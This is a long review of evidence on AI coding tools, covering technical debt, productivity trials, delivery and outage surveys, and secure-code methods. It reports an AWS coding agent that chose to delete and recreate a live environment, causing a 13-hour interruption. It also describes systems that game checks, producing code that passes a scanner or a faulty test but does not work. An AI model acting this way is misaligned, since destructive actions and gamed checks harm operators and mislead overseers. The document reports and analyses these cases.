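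The study's main weakness is that the projects that adopted Cursor may have differed from the others in ways the data don't show. For example, a developer might try Cursor because they are about to build a large feature, which would add complexity with or without it. He et al. chose comparison projects with similar activity over the previous six months, and the two groups' trends were similar before adoption, but neither check can detect a developer's plans. Many of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools as well, so the estimates describe the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools people already used, not the effect of using AI compared with using none.

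The results also may not apply to companies or current tools. The median repository that adopted Cursor had three contributors, and all the adopting repositories had done so by March 2025, only a month after Cursor made its agent mode the default.

### Duplicated code

GitClear is the best-known source for the claim that AI leads to more copied code. Its reports, beginning with *Coding on Copilot* in 2024, link the spread of AI assistants to more duplication and to more code that developers soon rewrite. GitClear sells tools for analysing repositories, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its figures track how code changed over time as assistants spread, but they don't separate the code that assistants wrote from the rest.

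The Cursor study is a stronger test because it has a comparison group, and it found no significant increase in duplication overall, though the heaviest users may have had a modest increase. But SonarQube usually counts code as duplicated only if it repeats at least ten statements in a row, or 100 small units such as names and symbols. The four copies of the importer's path-joining line would be far below that minimum.

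### Warnings as a stand-in for effort

Few studies have directly measured the extra work that technical debt causes. Gəruslu and colleagues found that the studies in their review usually inferred maintainability from properties of the code, such as code smells and rule violations, rather than from the effort later changes took. The Cursor study and *Debt Behind the AI Boom* do the same.

A count of warnings gives an unused variable the same weight as an `except Exception` that leaves thousands of customers with the wrong storage limit. The result also depends on the tool. Kraishan searched added lines for eight types of security weakness and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Xia and Miller used Semgrep, a more sophisticated scanner, and found 1.14 times as many security warnings per line in agents' code as in people's, and 1.51 times as many severe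 ones. Small errors in a search rule can also badly distort the count. An early version of Kraishan's search for unsafe file paths also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated that category about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

Some quality scores seem to predict part of the cost. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examines 465 pull requests by agents and reports an association between a code-quality score and the number of tokens agents used to review and fix them. The erosion score in SlopCodeBench, by contrast, was only weakly related to the cost of an agent's next step. Anyone using a score to estimate maintenance costs therefore has to check it against actual work first, and token counts do not measure developers' hours.

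Counting fixes is better, but it doesn't measure hours of work either, since one fix may take five minutes and another a week. People also have to find a fault before they can fix it, so a widely used program will have more fixes than an equally flawed one that nobody runs.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes a study that would avoid some of these problems. The title sounds like a finding, but the paper is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before there are any results. The researchers expect agents' fixes to contain more technical debt than people's, and expect that debt to grow faster from one release to the next, but they haven't tested either hypothesis yet.

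Coppola and colleagues plan to take issues that developers fixed before 2021, restore each project to its state before the fix, and have agents running GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 solve the same issues. Agents and people would then have identical tasks, and the human fixes would date from before AI coding tools were common. But the projects are public, so the original fixes may be in the models' training data, and the agents could partly reproduce them. The researchers will judge the results with 110 measures of the code itself, so even this study won't record how long anyone later spends working on that code.

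## Delivery speed, failed changes and outages in companies

Companies can measure effects that warnings and bug-fix counts miss, such as how long tasks take, how often releases fail and how often services go down. So far, AI tools seem to have increased the amount of code most companies write far more than the amount they release. Builds also broke more often for a while, then recovered. Most companies in vendors' surveys report incidents involving AI tools, but those surveys can't show whether generated code fails more often than other code.

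### Individual speed in METR's trials

In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers described 246 real tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

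The developers didn't notice the slowdown. Before the trial they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they believed they had needed 80 minutes when they had needed about 119. Surveys in which programmers estimate their own time savings may contain the same error.

The trial compares each developer's tasks with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers can't explain the result. But people who know a mature code base well probably gain less from an assistant than newcomers do. The models used in the trial are also many generations old.

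METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the raw results don't show whether AI saved time.

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they were holding back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

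A trial could greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has five tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and five that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 150 hours to 55, or by 63%. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

Some developers worked on something else while a coding agent ran, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Others said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they used AI. In those cases, task times with and without AI don't measure the same work.

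METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster developers have become. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the result more strongly, as a sign that recent models cause "material acceleration". The more cautious description fits the intervals better, though METR's interviews with participants also pointed to a speed-up.

A blogger's reanalysis gives some reason to doubt that leaving out the tasks developers refused to submit hid an enormous speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and only 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial saving. The missing tasks may still have been the ones that AI would have sped up most.

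Epoch AI measured merged work, which avoids having to persuade people to work without AI. It took pull requests from OpenAI's public repository for Codex and had three leading models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, the models estimated that person's output at more than 24 hours of such work. This is good evidence that some engineers now produce code much faster than they could by hand. But the repository belongs to a company that makes coding agents, so its engineers are not typical. The estimates also come from models, and they cover only writing a change, not whether anyone needed it or how much maintenance it will require.

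### More releases, and more of them failing

A company benefits from code only when it reaches users. The largest survey on this is *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) by DORA, a research group at Google Cloud. Nearly 5,000 technology professionals responded in June and July 2025. Of these, 95% used AI and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive, but 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated.

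DORA measures throughput by how often a team releases software, how long a finished change takes to reach production (the systems that customers use) and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. Delivery instability combines two ratios:

$$\text{change fail rate} = \frac{\text{releases that need immediate repair}}{\text{all releases}}$$

$$\text{rework rate} = \frac{\text{unplanned releases made because of an incident}}{\text{all releases}}$$

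A team that releases 40 times in a month and has to repair two of those releases immediately has a change fail rate of 5%. If it made four of the 40 releases only because something went wrong in production, its rework rate is 10%.

Respondents who used AI more reported both higher throughput and higher instability. A year earlier, DORA had also linked AI use to higher instability, but to lower throughput. The effects are small. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement".

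Both measures of instability are ratios, so releasing more often doesn't raise them by itself. DORA's result therefore suggests that a larger share of releases went wrong. But DORA's *Survey Questions* page shows that the data are self-reported, and a respondent whose team now has ten failures a month instead of five may overestimate the failure rate. The survey also can't establish cause, since a company might turn to AI because its product is already unstable. Google Cloud sells AI tools, which gives it little reason to exaggerate the failures.

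DORA's explanation is that AI amplifies what an organisation already does well or badly. The report's foreword gives the example of Adidas, where teams whose software was loosely connected to other systems reported productivity gains of 20–30%, while teams tied closely to the company's central business software saw little or no benefit. This is plausible because the second group would have to wait for other people's systems however quickly they wrote code. However, Adidas measured the gains partly by counting commits and pull requests, which reflect activity more than results.

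The 2025 survey appears to be DORA's latest of this kind. Harvey (2026) still relied on it in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk that the software news site InfoQ posted in October 2026. DORA also published a report in May 2026, but it is about return on investment (DevOps Paradox, *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says*, 2026).

### Builds that broke and then recovered

Unlike DORA, which relies on people's answers, CircleCI has records. It sells a continuous integration service, which automatically builds a product and runs its tests whenever somebody changes the code. Each run is called a workflow. Programmers usually make each change on its own feature branch and then merge it into the main branch, from which the company releases its product.

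For CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), the company analysed 28.7 million workflows from September 2025. The average number of workflows per day had grown 59% in a year, but most of the growth came from the busiest teams, and little of it reached main branches:

| Team | Change on feature branches | Change on the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| 90th percentile | +49.3% | +1.0% |
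| 95th percentile | +85.1% | +26.2% |

CircleCI concludes that fewer than one team in 20 can turn faster coding into faster delivery. The true share may be even lower, because some of the teams counted may be running small automated jobs instead of shipping software. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that workflows in the top group take 6 seconds on average, and compiling and testing a substantial product normally takes much longer.

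The success rate for workflows on main branches was also worrying at 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years. The median time to fix a failed build rose 13% to 72 minutes, although on main branches it fell slightly to 59 minutes.

A failed workflow is not the same as an outage, because if somebody merges a broken version of the document importer and the import test fails, the team can fix it before any customer uploads a file. Workflows can also fail because a test is unreliable or a network connection drops. CircleCI doesn't describe any way of telling AI-written changes from others in its account of its method, so the link to AI rests mostly on timing. The company also sells tools for validating AI-generated changes and advertises them at the end of the report.

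The decline in success rates is still too large to be explained by more code passing through. The rates were about 85% in 2023 and 2024. Suppose a team ran 100 workflows on its main branch and 15% failed. If it then ran 93, in line with the median team, and 29% failed, failures would rise from 15 to 27 even though the team was merging less.

The success rate then rose to 76.7% in the second quarter, according to a July update (CircleCI, 2026). *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, an October issue of CircleCI's newsletter, used data from more than 22 million workflows from August 2026 (Confident Commit, 2026). It reported that success rates had recovered from the five-year low, workflows were finishing sooner and teams were repairing broken main branches faster. Developers were probably using more AI by then, so the earlier slump probably wasn't an unavoidable result of generating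 more code. Better models, better checks or smaller changes could each explain the recovery, but the data don't show which of these was responsible.

Delivery didn't speed up to match the growth in feature-branch activity. Between the first quarter and August, the number of workflows active on a typical day grew 40% on feature branches and 17% on main branches. The median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day.

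Unfinished work has a cost, which the newsletter explains with Little's Law, a formula from the study of queues:

$$\text{average time per change} = \frac{\text{changes in progress}}{\text{changes finished per week}}$$

A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week takes an average of two weeks to finish each one. If agents let the team work on 40 changes at once but it still finishes only 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks. Other code in the product changes during the extra two weeks, so each change is more likely to conflict with somebody else's work.

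CircleCI suggests this only as one possible reason for the flat delivery figures. An active feature branch isn't always a change that someone intends to finish. A programmer might have agents build three versions of a feature, keep the best and discard the other two. That would look like a growing pile of unfinished work, but it could be a sensible approach when code takes little effort to produce.

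### Waiting for review

Code review is one likely bottleneck. CircleCI blames review backlogs on large changes that reviewers don't trust. Similarly, in a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, teams using AI said that the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*). Only 48.8% of the organisations used AI for any task connected with building, testing and releasing software, and 8% ran AI steps inside a build or test. Many companies may therefore have sped up writing code more than checking it.

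The slowdown isn't universal. Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026) covers 500 engineering leaders, of whom 57% still had people review every line of AI-generated code. Only 29% reported spending more time on code review. In a November survey of European IT leaders for CloudBees' *AI coding tools speed up development but fail to cut costs* (2026), 71% said AI had made development faster, but 34% reported spending at least an hour reviewing generated code for every hour saved in writing it. At that rate, review uses up all the time saved before any maintenance begins, although the programmer who wrote the code might still feel faster because a colleague does the reviewing. Harness and CloudBees both sell software-delivery tools.

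Developers' estimates of the time AI saves them have fallen sharply. In 2025, Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* reported that 68% of developers were saving more than 10 hours a week. A year later the share saving 10 hours or more was 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), and only 28% noticed much less friction than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output.

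Models were improving quickly that year, so the tools almost certainly didn't become that much worse. People may have started to count the time they spend checking or forgotten how long things used to take, or the mix of respondents may have changed. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 39 percentage points, so neither of Atlassian's figures is a reliable measurement of hours. If the newer one is roughly right, though, about a quarter of developers still save more than a full working day each week.

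Results differ just as much between individual companies. JetBrains' *How Top Teams Scale AI Agents* (2026) describes one organisation where 95% of people had adopted AI but delivery was no faster, and a software company, Fin, that tripled its pull requests and had 54% fewer defects in its backlog. Fin had assigned a whole team to run its agents and had strengthened its automated checks. JetBrains uses these cases to promote its own services. Fin's shorter backlog also doesn't prove that agents introduce fewer defects, since they may be clearing old ones faster, though that would still benefit its customers.

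### What the outage surveys counted

In October 2026 the news site LeadDev ran the headline "AI code causes real world production outages", based on a survey in which 81% of engineering leaders said they had seen an outage or near-outage in the past six months. The respondents were 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies with complex, mission-critical software. Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, sponsored the survey. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out.

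According to *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the leaders reported a "production incident or service outage linked to" their organisation's use of AI coding tools. An incident can be much smaller than an outage, and "linked to" is weaker than "caused by". Use of AI tools also includes an agent running a command, which involves no faulty code in the product. The finding therefore does not show that AI-generated code took down four in five companies.

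Two other vendors have published similar numbers. Qodo, which sells AI code review, released *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026). Digital IT News' *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees* (2026) covers an earlier CloudBees survey.

| Sponsor | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 | Production incident or service outage linked to the use of AI coding tools, in six months | 81% |
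| Qodo | 500 | At least one AI-related production incident | 89% |
| CloudBees | More than 200 | Production failures tied to AI-generated code | 81% |

These percentages count companies with at least one incident, so they would be high even if failures were very rare. Suppose each company makes *n* changes with AI tools in six months, and each change has a probability *p* of causing an incident. The chance of at least one incident is

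$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 1,000 changes and a 1 in 600 risk of an incident from each, the chance of at least one incident is 81%. With 10,000 changes, a risk of 1 in 6,000 gives the same result. A large company makes so many changes that almost any realistic failure rate will produce an incident sooner or later. If the same question were asked about code written entirely by people, the share would probably be even higher.

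Other results from these surveys are harder to dismiss. One in four of Qodo's respondents reported a complete system outage directly caused by AI-generated code. That is a much more serious event, though the figure depends on respondents identifying the cause correctly. In Undo's survey, 79% of the leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI, which agrees with CircleCI's flat figures for main branches. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully understands it.

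### Four different causes

Surveys group together failures that have little in common. An agent might write faulty code that people then release, or it might use its access to a live system to delete something. Better tests could catch the faulty code but would not prevent the deletion, which depends on the agent's permissions.

The best-known case of a destructive action happened at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. Engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes to a system behind a cost calculator for customers. According to a Financial Times report quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, the agent opted to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption without anyone releasing a faulty program. The newsletter argues that an engineer who lets a tool run unchecked is at fault, just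 as if the engineer had deleted the lines by hand. That seems right about responsibility, but a company choosing tools still needs to know how often an agent will take such an action.

Faulty generated code may have played a part in other Amazon outages. In early 2026 the company held an internal engineering meeting about a series of outages that Qodo links "in part" to AI-assisted changes. The Pragmatic Engineer suggests that less experienced engineers may have trusted AI output too much. It isn't clear how many of the outages would have happened anyway.

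Demand for AI can also cause outages. GitHub had five incidents in August 2026, which it linked in its own report to growth in the use of Copilot and of Actions, its service for running builds and tests. Smith (2026) explains in *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* that usage was outgrowing the systems behind it. Neither flawed generated code nor a destructive agent caused the incidents. An engineering leader whose team couldn't release software during one of them might still have called it AI-related.

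On 13 November 2026, Microsoft's Outlook failed for most of a day and Teams went down for businesses worldwide. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with it. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the company's first account of the cause. In July, Microsoft had released a fix for the servers that stand in front of its Microsoft 365 products. The fix contained a bug that made those servers lock up under a certain kind of load, which did not occur until more than three months later.

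Woodruff takes this as proof that code written and reviewed "the old way" can fail badly. Microsoft's statement doesn't fully support that, because it doesn't rule out that someone used an AI assistant to write the fix. Either way, ordinary tests often miss this kind of bug, like the slow `unique_names` function, which causes no trouble until it gets a very long list. If a company had released the same fix under an agent's name, the failure would probably have been counted in the surveys as another AI outage.

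### More changes at the same failure rate

Even if AI code is exactly as reliable as human code, a company that releases more of it will have more failures. The expected number is simply

$$\text{failed changes} = \text{changes released} \times \text{failure rate}$$

Suppose a company releases 200 changes a month, 5% of which fail, and then adopts agents and releases five times as many:

| Situation | Changes a month | Failure rate | Failed changes |
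|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Equally reliable code | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| More reliable code | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Less reliable code | 1,000 | 7% | 70 |

In the third row, each change is less than half as likely to fail as before, yet the company has twice as many failures. The failure rate would have to drop to 1% to keep failures at 10 a month. In the last row, the company has 60 more failures than before it used agents. The extra volume alone accounts for 40 of them, and the higher failure rate for the other 20.

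Fivefold growth is plausible for code as a whole. Developers made 7.38 billion commits on GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*). But most commits never become a separate release, and many are in projects that hardly anybody uses. The median team on CircleCI was merging no more often than before, so the multiplier for a typical company is probably much closer to one. He et al. found a similar limit in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, where the surge in new code faded after two months.

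The company in the second row has 50 failed changes a month instead of 10, but it also has 950 successful ones instead of 190, so it gets as much useful work per failure as before. Its customers may still consider this worse if the payment page goes down five times as often, particularly if most of the new changes are to features they never asked for. Failures also differ in severity, and a company that uses agents mainly for internal tools could have five times as many failed changes without any customer noticing.

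The failure rate also matters more when a team makes more changes. CircleCI calculates the time lost when a team's success rate on its main branch drops from 90% to 70% and each failure takes an hour to fix. A team making five changes a day has one extra failure daily and loses about 250 hours a year. At 500 changes a day, it has 100 extra failures daily and loses about 25,000 hours a year, the equivalent of 12 full-time engineers. The calculation counts an hour of somebody's time for every failure, so it overstates the loss if an agent does the repair or if one fault breaks several builds in a row.

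## Checks, instructions and training that narrow the gap

A company that merges more code can limit failures by making each change less likely to fail, and the easiest way to try is to ask the model for secure code. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, adding one sentence about security to the prompt nearly doubled the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol produced working, secure code, though the model still failed more than half of the tasks. Scanners, reviewers and extra training can catch or prevent some of the remaining flaws. However, several published security gains shrink or disappear once someone checks whether the secured code still works.

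### Reminders, named weaknesses and secure examples

The simplest instruction is a general reminder. Zhao and colleagues told the agent to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities", leaving it to work out which vulnerabilities matter. Wu and colleagues tested their own one-sentence reminder on four models. For three of them, it raised the share of code that was both working and secure by at least 15 percentage points and hardly changed how often the code worked.

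A prompt can also name the weaknesses that a task is likely to involve. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, compared several kinds of help on the 119 short tasks of CWEval, using four fairly small open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Without any security advice, 29.2% of the open-weight models' working programs failed the security tests. The table gives averages for those four models, with Sonnet 5.5 in the last column:

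| Help given | Works | Works and is secure | Working programs that are vulnerable | Sonnet 5.5: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 51.7% | 29% | 81.2% |
| General instruction and five CWE entries | 69.5% | 61.9% | 11% | 86.6% |
| Explanations with vulnerable and repaired code | 60.1% | 51.9% | 14% | 69.6% |
| Review by a second copy of the model | 79.1% | 59.1% | 25% | 87.9% |
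| SecGent (CWE entries, tests and repairs) | 79.6% | 71.6% | 10% | 92.1% |

The CWE entries made working programs much safer but reduced the number that worked. In one task, a function had to store values for web headers, and an attacker could add another header by including a line break in a value. Given the CWE entries, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote a function that checked for line breaks but also allowed only one language in the language header, so it rejected the normal value `en-US, en;q=0.9`.

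The entries were still worth adding, because about ten more programs in every 100 were both working and secure. Al Mamun and Uddin present the overall result as a trade-off between security and function. Most of the lost function came from Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose share of working programs fell from 76.5% to 65.4%. Sonnet 5.5's share rose from 84.7% to 89.6%.

Code examples did much worse than the CWE entries. One likely reason is that an example comes from a different task, so the model copies a check that doesn't fit. Giving the model a finished function to call, such as the importer's `safe_path`, would avoid that problem, but this experiment didn't test that. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that models write safer code when a library's default is safe, which suggests that providing such a function would help.

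Finding the right CWE entry takes some work, because a request for a header function doesn't mention line breaks. When Al Mamun and Uddin searched the catalogue with the text of the task, the right weakness was among the first five results only 47.1% of the time. Their system, SecGent, has a model write an insecure solution and explain what is wrong with it, then adds that text to the search. Together with rewritten catalogue entries and a second ranking step, this raised the figure to 89.1%.

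A general instruction helped a full coding agent less. On 48 of the tasks, Al Mamun and Uddin told Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, either to check that its code worked or to make it both working and secure. The security prompt raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share that worked from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that was both secure and working barely changed, from 86.7% to 87.9%. The drop in working programs is equivalent to failing two or three more tasks every time, so a few tasks could account for it.

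### When the secured program stops working

A method can make working programs look safer by producing fewer of them. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compares two prompts for BaxBench's web backends, one with specific security requirements and one that doesn't mention security. Attacks failed against 86% of the working programs written with the requirements and 65% of those written without them. But the two prompts produced almost the same number of programs that were both working and secure, 18 of 28 with the requirements and 17 without. Those figures imply that only about 21 of the programs written with the requirements worked, compared with about 26 of those written without them.

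The document importer could easily fail in this way. *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows an attempt to secure a similar program with `realpath`, a C function that finds where a path really leads. By default, `realpath` returns nothing if the file doesn't exist, and an importer normally writes files that don't exist yet. With this fix, a crafted archive can no longer overwrite the server's settings, so the security test passes, but the importer can't save a customer's letter either.

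Yu and colleagues tested five methods for generating secure code on six models, all now old. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the SecGuide method raised the security score from 49% to 70%. But that score covers only programs that compile, and the share of programs that worked fell from 74% to 31%. The share that were both working and secure fell from 43% to 29%, so a user would have been better off without the method. Their own system, MACGEN, raised the share that were both working and secure by about 20 percentage points on average across the six models, mostly with little loss of function.

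The most dramatic figures come from Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*. They tested SVEN, which steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder, which fine-tunes it on secure code, and PromSec, which keeps repairing a program until a scanner stops finding weaknesses. They checked the results with CodeQL and with tests of both function and security:

| Method | CodeQL finds no weakness | Does not run correctly | Passes function and security tests |
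|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

Tessa and colleagues say in their abstract that 37–60% of the "secure" outputs didn't work, but these percentages are shares of all the programs they expected to get. Among the programs that CodeQL passed, the share that didn't work is probably somewhat higher. Even if every program that CodeQL flagged was also broken, that share is at least 44% for SafeCoder, 50% for SVEN and 59% for PromSec.

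PromSec's results also show that a system that optimises for a scanner can produce code that passes a scan but doesn't work. When Tessa and colleagues added useless code to the programs PromSec had to repair, its score from the scanner Bandit rose from 88% to as much as 98%. They think the extra code triggered more rounds of repair. When they reversed the security advice in the comments (for example, to "disable input validation"), CodeQL passed 99.4% of the results, but 70.8% of them didn't run correctly.

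These results don't prove that the methods broke the code. They came from models such as CodeGen, CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, which often write broken programs anyway, and the comparison doesn't include the same models without the security methods. In a separate check by Tessa and colleagues on HumanEval, SVEN lowered the pass rate of a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 14.0% to 11.7%, which is a real loss, but the model already failed most of the time without SVEN.

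The joint scores also contain an error. The reported rate of secure, working code is *higher* when programs must satisfy every scanner as well as the tests than when they must only pass the tests (10.2% against 3.0% for SafeCoder), but adding requirements can't make more programs pass. The finding that scanners greatly overstate security is probably still right because the gaps are so large, but the ratios of 7 to 21 that Tessa and colleagues calculate are not reliable.

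### Scanners, security tests and merge gates

Static analysis is quick, can cover a whole repository and doesn't need anyone to write an attack. It produces both false positives (warnings about safe code) and false negatives (real flaws it misses).

False positives can outnumber real findings even when the scanner is fairly accurate. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a vulnerability. A scanner detects 60% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950:

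$$\text{share of warnings that are real} = \frac{30}{30 + 95} = 24\%$$

The team has to read 125 warnings to find 30 vulnerabilities, and the scanner misses the other 20. At ten minutes per warning, the 95 false alarms take about 16 hours to read. The team could make the scanner less sensitive, but it would then usually miss more vulnerabilities. The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were vulnerable, 60% of the same scanner's warnings would be correct.

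Security tests have the opposite strengths. A test that imports an archive containing `../settings.ini` produces few false alarms, but it covers only that attack, and somebody has to think of it. SecGent tries to automate this step by having a model write one functional test and one security test before any code exists. The part of the system that writes the code has no access to these tests. If the code fails, SecGent attempts a repair and keeps the new version only if it passes a test the old one failed and still passes everything the old one passed.

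Across the five models, SecGent kept 291 repairs. Al Mamun and Uddin checked these with CWEval's tests and found that 71 had turned a failing program into a working, secure one, 11 had done the reverse, and 209 hadn't changed the overall verdict. The gains were mostly in function, since 66 of the 71 successful repairs started from a program that didn't work.

Some of the failures came from mistakes in the generated tests. One task was to list the files in a folder, and the model's first answer was correct and secure. But the generated test wrongly required the folder's own name to be in the list. The repair added a made-up entry with that name, the test passed, and SecGent replaced the correct program with the wrong one.

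SecGent may need about nine model calls for a program that would otherwise take one. Most of the benefit comes from the advice rather than the tests. For Gemma 4, better advice alone raised the joint rate from 49.9% to 72.3%, and adding tests and repairs raised it to 77.1%.

A team can apply the same rule to its whole test suite by refusing to merge any change that makes an earlier test fail. The evidence for this is stronger. In SWE-Maintain, agents were at a disadvantage when building on their own code, but the disadvantage disappeared if that code passed the earlier tests. Running the tests takes computing time, and an unreliable test sometimes delays a good change. The rule also catches only regressions that the tests cover, so it would have missed all four copies of the importer's path flaw.

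### How many defects reviewers find

AI reviewers miss most of the bugs in one recent benchmark. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced bugs from SWE-bench Verified to the pull requests that introduced them. They gave each pull request to AI reviewers and checked whether any comment identified the bug. They also measured the share of comments that were useful, including valid suggestions about anything else in the code.

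The two best of the nine systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each found about a third of the 174 bugs, and 46% and 49% of the most serious ones. Both were set up to criticise and revise their own reviews. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of all the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by its comments alone could easily greatly overestimate how many bugs it was catching.

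Human reviewers have no score on this benchmark, but the bugs had all got past whatever review the projects did at the time. An AI reviewer that finds a third of them is catching bugs that people missed, so the result is better than it sounds. However, Pereira and colleagues made the task easier by using a model to remove bugs that weren't visible in the code, and the AI reviewers may have seen the later fixes in their training data. Newer models may do better.

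Giving an AI reviewer more to read doesn't necessarily help. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares reviews of 350 pull requests, with the models seeing either the changed lines alone or more of the surrounding code. Adding the contents of whole files without structure made the models worse at finding problems that depended on context. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) follows defects through repeated rounds of review, as developers discuss and revise a change. Both of the existing review tools it tested missed a large share of the defects.

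AI review improved short programs in Al Mamun and Uddin's experiment, where a second copy of the model criticised each one for up to three rounds. This raised the open-weight models' share of working programs by about six percentage points, but a quarter of those programs were still vulnerable. A general reviewer tends to look for the same kind of mistake as an ordinary test. Asking one AI reviewer to check function and another to check security can also go wrong if they read each other's comments. In the `realpath` example, the reviewer checking function started commenting on security and missed that the program no longer worked. MACGEN avoids this by passing each agent only the plan or findings it needs.

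Human reviewers are an inconsistent standard for judging these tools. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many human-written changes that their own projects had merged. Three expert developers who classified AI review comments for Pereira and colleagues also often disagreed, with pairwise agreement between 0.48 and 0.75. Pereira and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to assist people rather than to decide what gets merged. That is sensible for tools that miss two out of three bugs, but it means people still have to review the code.

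### Agents that do the repairs

If agents can repair old code reliably, technical debt is much less of a burden. The most encouraging evidence comes from Spotify, where background agents maintain code without a programmer at the keyboard. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that the company had merged more than 1,500 of their changes by November 2025. More recently, agents helped complete a Java migration across its backend services in three days, according to Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*.

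Migrations are unusually well suited to agents because the goal is clear, the same edit recurs in many places, and building the program and running its tests reveals many mistakes. It takes more judgement to find four differently written copies of a path-joining line and decide how a shared function should behave. A count of merged changes leaves out failed attempts and the time engineers spent preparing and checking the work.

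Automatic checks also limit where agents can work. In December 2025, the checks around Spotify's agent ran only on one type of Linux machine, according to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025). That was enough for its backend and web software, but iPhone apps have to be built and tested on Apple computers. A company that wants agents to reduce its technical debt may first have to spend money on machines and tests.

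The results for repairing vulnerabilities are weaker. Of the 58 repairs in SecGent that made a program secure, 48 also fixed its functionality, and 30 of those began with code that didn't build. The other ten fixed only a security flaw. CWEval's programs are also short, so these results may not apply to an agent working in a large repository. Siddiq and colleagues found that models were badly overconfident about their vulnerability repairs, so a team shouldn't rely on an agent's report that it has fixed a flaw.

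### Training for security and quality

Training could make models write secure code by default, without a longer prompt each time. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) review methods that fine-tune models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. Real pairs are scarce, so some researchers generate them, for example by prompting a model to write vulnerable code and then having that code repaired. Other methods use reinforcement learning with security rules or rewards.

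Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason models write insecure code. Patir and colleagues wrote 6,382 questions about secure coding, and current models scored far above chance. Models that scored higher also wrote secure, working code more often, but they frequently failed to apply the principles in their code. This suggests that training models on more text about security would help less than training them to write code that has to withstand an attack.

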